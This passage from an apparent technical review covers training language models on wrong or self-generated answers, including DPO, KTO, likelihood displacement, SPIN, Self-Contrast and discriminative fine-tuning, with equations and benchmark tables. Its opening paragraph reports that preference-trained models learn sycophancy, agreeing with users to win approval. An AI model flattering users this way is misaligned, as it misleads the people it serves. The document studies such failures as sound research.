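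Cheng argues that it is hard to say which answer is better. A person has to weigh accuracy, tone, length, safety and other qualities, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. These qualities also affect one another. For example, an expert and a beginner need different amounts of detail, which changes what counts as concise. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture such preferences. A model trained on comparisons instead learns simpler features that tend to go with approval, such as agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

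According to Cheng, a false statement, a contradiction or instructions for making malware are wrong regardless of the answer's other qualities, and a reviewer can check for each one separately. Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's view of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it. Each new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted answers, so after enough of them, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable, and the model's earlier training will supply the details.

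NSR improves a model without ever rewarding a right answer, so it appears to fit this account. But mathematics has almost the opposite of the structure Cheng describes. The right result is a single number, and there are endless ways to get it wrong, as Liu and colleagues observed about Roger's tennis balls. A list of errors short enough to write out therefore can't be the reason NSR works in mathematics.

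Zhu and colleagues did not compare prohibitions with human preferences either. Their PPO and GRPO runs took rewards from the same answer checker as NSR. The checker marks answers right or wrong, and the methods differ only in which group they train on. NSR's near match with PPO is therefore evidence about how to use a given set of marks, not about whether people give more useful feedback when they point out faults than when they choose between answers.

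A written rule against an answer excludes it permanently, but a gradient step only makes it less likely, and a later penalty on a different answer can make it more likely again, as with 12 and 10 above. The set of permitted answers therefore doesn't keep shrinking during training. On SynLogic, 300 steps of such penalties left Qwen's performance unchanged. Cheng expects probability to concentrate around correct answers as training suppresses the errors, but this happens only if the model already gives correct answers a reasonable share of the probability.

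A model that politely declines every request can obey most prohibitions, even strict ones, and still be useless. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes reserving negative constraints for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. Including factual accuracy is questionable, because a model that doesn't know a town's population won't learn it from a list of wrong figures.

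The proposal is most plausible for safety, where an acceptable alternative is often easy to find. A model that sometimes gives instructions for making a weapon can usually also refuse, so penalising the instructions can shift probability to a refusal. NSR worked for Wu and colleagues under similar conditions. Cheng's main practical example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Many of those principles are prohibitions, but the method doesn't rely on negative feedback alone, because it also trains the model to imitate the revised answers and uses comparisons made by an AI.

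Cheng presents no new experiments, but predicts that more capable models will write shorter and denser answers and flatter users less. Confirming this would be weak evidence about the cause, because many other training choices affect length and flattery. A more direct test would compare copies of one model trained on faults that people marked in a set of answers with copies trained on the same people's choices between pairs from that set. Repeating it with a weaker model would show whether prohibitions still work when good behaviour is rare to begin with.

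## Preference training on pairs the model generated itself

An answer checker, rather than a human judge, can sort a model's own answers into right–wrong pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). In 2024 this approach clearly beat imitation on school mathematics, but only after its developers added an imitation term to the loss. DPO's loss depends on how likely the right answer is relative to the wrong one, so it can fall even while the right answer becomes less likely.

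### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an objective that developers already used for training on human preferences. It rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before this training:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(q,a)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

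The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{\,r(q,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(q,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$$

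Earlier methods trained a reward model and then optimized a policy against it. DPO instead expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Apart from the term in $Z(q)$, an answer's reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward, and it needs no separate reward model.

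To learn from comparisons, DPO assumes that a judge prefers answer $a^+$ to answer $a^-$ with probability $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both answers belong to the same question, so $Z(q)$ cancels. The loss is the negative log of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log R^+ - \beta \log R^-\right)$$

Here $R^+$ and $R^-$ are each answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference. If the reference also generated the answers, these ratios are the whole-answer likelihood ratios that NFT uses.

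Both ratios are 1 at the start of training, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, whichever answer the model favours. The gradient raises the log-probability of $a^+$ and lowers that of $a^-$ with the same weight, which shrinks as the gap between their implicit rewards grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

The reference policy restrains training less when the labels come from a checker. If 75% of people prefer one answer to another, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference $\sigma$ is 0.75, which happens at a finite gap. A checker always marks the right answer as better, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the predicted preference reaches 99% only when $R^+/R^-$ is about $10^{20}$.

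### A checker in place of a judge

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied DPO to reasoning with Llama-2-70B-Chat. On GSM8K, a round of their method ran as follows:

1. The current model wrote 30 answers to each of about 7,500 training questions. A program compared each final answer with the stored one and sorted the answers into right and wrong.
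2. The program went through the two lists in parallel to form 10 pairs per question, starting a list again when it ran out. It skipped questions with no wrong answers. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
3. The model trained on these pairs, with its own copy from the start of the round as the reference. The trained model then generated the answers for the next round.

Pang and colleagues added an imitation term to the DPO loss:

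$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid q)}{|a^+|}$$

The term rewards the model for making the right answer likely in absolute terms, averaged over the answer's tokens. The GSM8K experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The other two tests in the table are ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
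|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitating right answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO after imitation | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with imitation term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with imitation term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

These scores come from an earlier generation of models. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a tenth of the size, scored 63.2% on MATH before any further training. The comparison between methods is still useful because all of them started from the same model.

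Plain DPO did worse than imitation on both mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. One round of DPO with an added imitation term beat imitation alone by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH. For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the model's right answers for each question. ARC-Challenge has no written solutions, so its preferred answers all came from the model. SPIN and Self-Contrast, two methods for tasks without a checker, apply DPO-style losses to pairs in which the preferred answer is always a demonstration.

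Pang and colleagues also found that training a model to imitate only the right answers raised the probability of the wrong ones almost as much, presumably because the two share so much text. DPO with the imitation term made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

A second round of training on new answers brought GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, compared with 74.8% from doubling the number of pairs in the first round. But later rounds had fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then to 5,000.

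### Two right answers and fourteen wrong ones

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets 2 right. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2 × 14 = 28 possible pairs. Training on one random pair leaves 14 of the 16 answers unused. If each answer could appear in only one pair, there would be two pairs and 12 wrong answers left over. Pang and colleagues' procedure would make 10 pairs, using each right answer five times and leaving out four wrong ones.

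Training on all 28 pairs uses every answer. Each right answer appears in 14 pairs and each wrong one in two, so each right answer gets seven times the weight. NFT and GRPO give the same ratio on their first step. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that GRPO with binary rewards can be rewritten as a contrast over all right-wrong pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradients of DPO and GRPO from the same right-minus-wrong differences and finds that the two gradients differ only in the positive weights on those differences.

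Pairing therefore has no disadvantage on the first step if the loss covers every pair. Using a single random pair also gives an update in the right direction on average, but the update is noisier because it estimates the effect of 14 wrong answers from one of them.

The noise seems to matter little in practice. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics using either one random pair per question or the average loss over all pairs, and saw no substantial difference in performance. One likely reason is that the noise averages out over many questions. Training on two answers instead of a whole group also saves memory.

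### KTO and unpaired answers

KTO avoids pairs altogether. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based its loss on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for a single answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma\left(\beta(\log R - z_0)\right)\right] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma\left(\beta(z_0 - \log R)\right)\right] & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

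The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model. To save compute, the program pairs questions in a batch with answers to other questions and averages the log ratios. The loss counts a good answer as a gain only if its log ratio exceeds $z_0$.

KTO's loss has a lower bound of zero, and its gradient shrinks when an answer's ratio is very high or very low. This limits the effect of mislabelled answers, but it can also keep the model from learning from hard examples it needs.

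The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight on good answers 1 to 1.5 times that on bad ones. With 2 right answers for every 14 wrong ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ would be between 7 and 10.5. The low end of that range matches the seven-to-one ratio that NFT and GRPO use.

In one experiment, KTO brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO. In another, a Llama-7B model trained with KTO on only 10% of the good answers still beat one trained with DPO on the full data. Both experiments used general preference datasets rather than checked answers from the model itself.

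### How the loss can fall with the right answer

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio $R^+/R^-$, so halving the probabilities of both the right and the wrong answer leaves it unchanged. NFT's loss has a separate term for each answer. Its implicit negative policy models the distribution of wrong answers, which determines how much probability should remain for the right ones.

Suppose the pair in the example about Roger's tennis balls is the first right answer and the wrong answer ending in 12. The table compares two possible results of training, giving the DPO loss for $\beta = 0.1$ and the sum of NFT's whole-answer losses on the same two answers, with a success rate of 0.3.

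| | Before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11 (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 + 3 = 8, 8 + 3 = 11 (right) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 12 (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 + 2 = 7 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Chance of a right answer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| NFT loss | 0 | −0.99 | 0.35 |

In both results, $R^+/R^-$ is 10, so the DPO loss is the same. But in result B, the preferred answer has lost half its probability, and the model now gets the question wrong 85% of the time. NFT's loss rises in result B because the right answer became less likely.

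DPO's gradient weight also shrinks more slowly than NFT's penalty, which fades as a wrong answer becomes unlikely. After the tenfold change in the ratio, DPO's weight is still 89% of its initial value.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred answer's probability. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the danger is greater in mathematics because few answers are correct.

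### Why similar answers cause displacement

Displacement arises because a language model computes the scores of different answers from shared internal values. If each answer had its own separately adjustable score, one DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, which would always make the preferred answer more likely.

To predict the next token, the model produces a vector called a hidden embedding and compares it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a one-dimensional example, suppose "No" is at −1, "Never" at −1.5 and "Yes" at +1. A DPO step with "No" preferred and "Never" rejected moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, towards "Yes".

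With a step size of 1, the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 0.5 and 0.75, and that of "Yes" rises by 0.5. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" started at probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, they end at 0.46, 0.12 and 0.42. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is the only token whose probability has risen.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The effect therefore doesn't require long answers or conflicting training examples.

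For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected answers, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more alike. The researchers ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by this score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict how much probability they lost.

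### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo the behaviour developers are trying to strengthen. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to each unsafe request. A judge model marked whether each response was a refusal, and refusals were preferred over other responses. A reward model broke ties, although random tie-breaking gave similar results.

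Llama and Gemma already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the preferred and rejected responses were both refusals. The training was supposed to teach only refusal, but DPO moved probability away from refusals in general. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

A checker that pairs right answers only with wrong ones would never pair two refusals, but right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem can also be nearly identical. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the updates from preferred and rejected answers on three datasets in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*. The two updates opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or general conversations, and the wrong answers' gradients were consistently larger. When they trained on a fixed set of answers with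 rewards of +1 and −1, both right and wrong answers became less probable.

### Displacement in GRPO

GRPO shows a milder form of the same effect, because the right answers in each group counteract it. Deng and colleagues found it in their single-update experiments and named it lazy likelihood displacement. They traced it to the same similarity between hidden embeddings that Razin and colleagues had found in DPO.

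NTHR finds the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties most reduce the probability of correct answers, and weakens those penalties. In one example, a model had to count the odd primes below 30 and missed one. NTHR weakened the penalties on tokens such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belonged to valid steps.

NTHR raised GRPO's average score by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered each test problem only once, which weakens the evidence. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, comes entirely from five more correct answers on a 40-problem competition test, and the model did worse on two of the other four tests.

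### Other remedies

The imitation term of Pang and colleagues directly counters displacement because it grows when the right answer becomes less likely. In their GSM8K runs, the log-probability of the right answers fell during training with plain DPO and rose with the added term. The DPO baseline in the NFT experiments needed a similar term to train stably.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising refusals further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. For a model with few right answers to hard questions, discarding most pairs would leave little training data on those questions.

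*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few tokens with sharply falling probabilities cause much of the displacement, and adds a regularisation term that keeps the preferred answers' probabilities roughly stable under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective DPO is derived from with other measures of distance from the reference model.

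The method of Oh and colleagues, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), weakens a penalty before the damage occurs. It builds on a simpler method, Off-RL, that multiplies each answer's push by the answer's average probability per token, so penalties fade as wrong answers become unlikely. By then, the shared steps may already have suffered. FPA uses a forecast of the probability instead, which it gets by extending each logit's change since the start of training:

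$$h_{\text{forecast}} = h_\theta + \lambda\,(h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}})$$

If a token's logit has fallen from 3 to 2 and $\lambda = 2$, the forecast is 0. The penalty therefore weakens as soon as the logit starts to fall.

### Self-generated pairs compared with imitation

Oh and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on identical data. They sampled eight answers to each MATH training problem once, then used each method to train three models on those answers. The table gives average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks.

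| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Imitation | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with imitation term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| Off-RL | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

DPO beat imitation by 7.1 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and matched it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither method improved Llama much. KTO was better than DPO on one model and worse on two. The imitation term that Pang and colleagues found crucial made DPO worse on Qwen3-4B-Base and changed little on the others.

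FPA did best on all three models. Oh and colleagues attribute this mainly to its lighter penalties on wrong answers. However, FPA raised the Qwen3 average by 5.5 points over Off-RL, while using the forecast only for wrong answers raised it by just 1.6. Using the forecast only for right answers made the model collapse, so the two uses seem to depend on each other.

These results show that using wrong answers can improve substantially on imitation alone when the dataset is fixed, but they don't establish that DPO is a reliable way to use them. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, DPO did worse than imitation with fresh samples.

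### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model generated new answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on MATH500 before training and 53.7% after DPO on pairs it had generated beforehand. DPO reached 58.9% when the updated model generated new pairs every 100 steps and 58.7% when it did so at every step. GRPO scored 58.1%. The last three scores are within the margin of error, so DPO matched GRPO on either schedule.

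The imitation term did not help here either. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the right answers' probabilities had not fallen much, so the term had little to correct. The reference model still mattered, because when it stayed fixed during training, the model's answers were more likely to become very short, and its reward fell when they did.

DPO's weak results in mathematics may therefore come as much from old samples as from its loss. However, generating fresh samples takes a lot of compute, and a better loss can partly make up for not having them. On two GPUs, FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours, including the time to generate its answers, while DAPO, using fresh samples, needed about 17 hours to reach a similar score.

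## Treating the model's own answers as negatives when only demonstrations exist

A program can't easily grade advice about insomnia, but a dataset may contain a demonstration of good advice. Three methods train on such demonstrations and assume that the model's own answers are worse. SPIN pairs each demonstration with one answer from the model's previous version, and Self-Contrast pairs it with many. Discriminative fine-tuning tries to make the model favour the demonstration over all other possible answers. Each has outperformed plain imitation in its developers' experiments, but none directly checks whether the answers it penalises are bad.

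### Playing against the previous model

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The old version answers every prompt in the dataset, and the new version is trained to tell these answers from the demonstrations. The new version then becomes the old version for the next round and writes new answers, which should be harder to tell from the demonstrations.

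*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) points out that SPIN uses the DPO loss, with the demonstration $a^+$ as the winner, the model's own answer $a^-$ as the loser and the old policy as the reference.

Chen, Deng and colleagues reach it another way. They start with a score for how much an answer resembles a demonstration, then look for the policy that earns the highest score without moving too far from the old one. If the score is $\beta \log R$, where $R$ is the answer's likelihood ratio, that policy is the trained policy itself, so one network can serve as both the scorer and the policy.

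### Why SPIN stops at the demonstrations

If the old policy already gives answers with the same probabilities as the source of the demonstrations, then in any pair of one demonstration and one model answer, either answer is equally likely to be the demonstration. Favouring one answer lowers the loss when it is the demonstration, but raises the loss by at least as much when it is the model's own, because the loss curve is convex. Training therefore cannot lower the overall loss. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove this, and also prove that if the two distributions differ, training can still lower the loss for some value of $\beta$.

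Whether SPIN gets to that point is another matter. They show that a round trained to its exact optimum would produce

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations. With $\beta = 1$, the model matches the demonstrations after one round. With $\beta = 0.1$, it overshoots. If there are two possible answers, and the demonstrations use the first 60% of the time and the old policy 50%, the new policy uses it 98% of the time. The next round would overshoot in the other direction by even more. On a log scale, each round multiplies the mismatch by $1 - 1/\beta$, which is −9 here, so exact training would settle down only if $\beta$ were above 0.5.

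Chen, Deng and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the fourth. Their low learning rates and two passes over the data per round presumably kept the model far from each round's optimum.

### SPIN's gains

SPIN started from a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of conversations, and used 50,000 prompts from that set. The average in the table covers six tests, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

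| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8 | 43.7 | 58.1 |
| One more pass of imitation | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.2 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 33.4 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.8 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 63.2 |

Training the model further to imitate the demonstrations made it slightly worse, while SPIN raised its average score by 5 points with no new demonstrations. By the second round, SPIN had also overtaken DPO, which used preference pairs based on GPT-4's ratings.

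Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat conversations. It was therefore fairly safe to presume that a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were worse, and SPIN was partly getting more training value out of a stronger model's conversations. The gain shrank to 0.2 points in the fourth round, and they interpret this as the model approaching its limit. However, they had cut the learning rate to a fifth in the third round and raised $\beta$ in the fourth, and both changes would shrink the gains by themselves.

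### Instability in later rounds

Two overlapping teams ran SPIN for five rounds in follow-up papers, and both found that its average score peaked in the third. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Mistral-7B in *SPACE*, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report results for the fine-tuned Zephyr-7B in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. The papers also propose replacements for SPIN, called SPACE and T-SPIN respectively. Each average covers ten tests, but the set of tests differs between the two models.

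| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

Both papers attribute the problem to the structure of SPIN's loss. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, their likelihood ratios cancel and the loss is constant, so any policy is equally good. This is true of a single identical pair, but the loss need not be constant when the two distributions match. Most pairs would still contain two different texts, and the argument about swapped pairs shows that leaving the policy unchanged then minimizes the loss. Other possible causes are overshooting from a small $\beta$ and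 finite-sample noise once the real differences have become small.

SPACE trains the model as a classifier that labels each answer as a demonstration or its own. With one self-generated answer per demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log \frac{R^+}{1 + R^+} - \log \frac{1}{1 + R^-}$$

Each answer has its own term, as in NFT. The push against a self-generated answer has weight $R^-/(1+R^-)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start of a round to 0.09 when the answer has lost 90% of its probability. The exact optimum is the distribution of demonstrations, with no overshoot.

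Wang, Chen and colleagues also found likelihood displacement in SPIN. The demonstrations became less likely during training, and the gap in likelihood between them and the model's own answers widened only because the model's answers fell faster. Under SPACE, the demonstrations became more likely.

T-SPIN adds a third answer, $a^0$, written by the model before any self-play:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \ell\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+)}{\pi_\theta(a^-)}\right) + 0.1\, \ell\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^-)}{\pi_\theta(a^0)}\right), \qquad \ell(x) = \log(1 + e^{-x})$$

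The second term gives the model something to learn even when its latest answers are as good as the demonstrations, but it assumes that those answers are better than the model's original ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues also removed the reference policy from the loss, because SPIN rewards changes in probability, while a model's output depends on the probabilities themselves. In nearly half of their SPIN training pairs, the demonstration had gained more than the model's own answer but was still less likely.

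On the same 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN averaged 42.6 after two rounds, compared with 40.7 for two passes of imitation. Imitating all 200,000 demonstrations gave 42.0. Most of T-SPIN's improvement over the starting model comes from two of the ten tests, GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check.

### Many negatives for each demonstration

Self-Contrast, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs only one round. It starts from a model that has already imitated the demonstrations and proceeds as follows:

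1. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, or 64 when training will use 16 negatives.
2. The program uses the embedding model to rank the answers by similarity to the demonstration and discards the most similar ones, which are the likeliest to be good. On two of the three datasets it discards 75% of them, and on the third 25%.
3. The program picks $m$ of the remaining answers at random and pairs each with the demonstration. The model trains on the average DPO loss:

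$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log R^+ - \beta \log R_j^-\right)$$

Liu and colleagues argue that additional negatives can partly replace additional preference pairs. Since bad answers are more varied than good ones, they assume that the gradients from bad answers vary far more too. If the variances are $\sigma_1^2$ for good answers and $\sigma_2^2$ for bad ones, and the two kinds of gradient are uncorrelated, $l$ ordinary pairs and one demonstration with $m$ negatives have these errors:

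$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{l} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma_1^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{m}$$

For example, let $\sigma_1^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 9$. One ordinary pair has an error of 10. One demonstration with eight negatives has an error of about 2.1, roughly the same as nearly five ordinary pairs. Using sixteen negatives gives the same error as 6.4 pairs, but adding more can never do better than 10 pairs, because the error from the single demonstration remains.

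The argument applies only to random error, because it assumes that self-generated negatives push the model in the right direction on average. If some of them are good answers, the average direction is off, and adding more such negatives doesn't correct it.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B. On MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations out of 10. For HH-RLHF, a safety dataset, the figure is how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the demonstration under a reward model. Liu and colleagues used the reward model only for evaluation.

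| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat data | MT-Bench, Nectar data | Win rate, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| DPO on preference pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| SPIN, one round | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

Self-Contrast beat imitation and DPO on all three measures, even with a single negative. Liu and colleagues think it helped that the negatives were the model's own mistakes, whereas the preference data contained other models' answers. The advantage was less clear on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where, with the UltraChat prompts, DPO averaged 59.7 and Self-Contrast at most 59.2.

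Going from 8 negatives to 16 helped little except on HH-RLHF. Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar limit with SPACE. Tripling the negatives raised the first-round average from 50.2 to 51.3, but both versions scored 51.8 by the third round, and the larger set took nearly three times as long to generate and train on.

### Scoring a demonstration against every possible answer

*Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question that language models have often got wrong, "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" The demonstration is a sentence ending in "9.9", and the bad answer is the same sentence ending in "9.11". Training the model to imitate the demonstration makes the right ending more likely, but the wrong one may remain likely too. If the probability of the right ending rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and that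 of the wrong one falls from 0.65 to 0.5, the model is still more likely to give the wrong ending than the right one.

Their method, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), borrows from image classification. A classifier that trains on a photo of a dog learns to score "dog" above every other label, and nobody has to state that "dog" is preferable to "cat". DFT treats each possible text as a label. It defines the discriminative likelihood of the demonstration as

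$$P_d(a^+ \mid q) = \frac{\exp\left(s_\theta(q, a^+)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a} \exp\left(s_\theta(q, a)/\tau\right)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers, $s_\theta$ is a score and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how much the highest scores dominate. In the main version, the score is the answer's log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$. Maximising the discriminative likelihood then means minimising

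$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid q) + \tau \log \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid q)^{1/\tau}$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation loss. The second is meant to lower the probability of the other answers, such as the one ending in "9.11".

No computer can add up the second term directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible answers of just ten tokens. Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from a few samples. In their general-purpose experiment, the base model, as it was before fine-tuning, writes answers with the instruction "You are an unhelpful assistant." added to the prompt. Dividing each answer's contribution by its probability of being sampled corrects for the fact that some answers come up more often than others:

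$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid q)^{1/\tau}}{\pi_0(a_j \mid \tilde q)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\tilde q$ is the prompt with the added instruction, and $B$ is the number of sampled answers, which was 2 in this experiment. Because the base model never changes, it can generate all the answers before training starts.

The gradient of a logarithm involves dividing by the quantity inside it, so an error in $\hat g$ distorts the whole gradient, and the distortion doesn't average out. To reduce it, DFT stores a moving average $u$ for each question, which starts at 1, and divides by that instead:

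$$u \leftarrow (1 - \gamma)\,u + \gamma\, \hat g$$

### What the moving average does

The best temperature in both of Guo and colleagues' experiments was $\tau = 1$. At this value, the sum in the loss is the total probability of all answers, which is always 1. Its logarithm is therefore zero, so the discriminative likelihood equals the ordinary likelihood and exact DFT would be the same as imitation. The improvement over imitation must come from the approximation, which uses a few sampled bad answers in place of all the others.

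This also suggests another reason the moving average matters. Without it ($\gamma = 1$), the total push against the sampled answers is always as strong as the push towards the demonstration, however unlikely those answers have become. With one sampled answer, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid q) + \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid q)$ plus a constant, which combines imitation with reversed imitation and has no lower bound.

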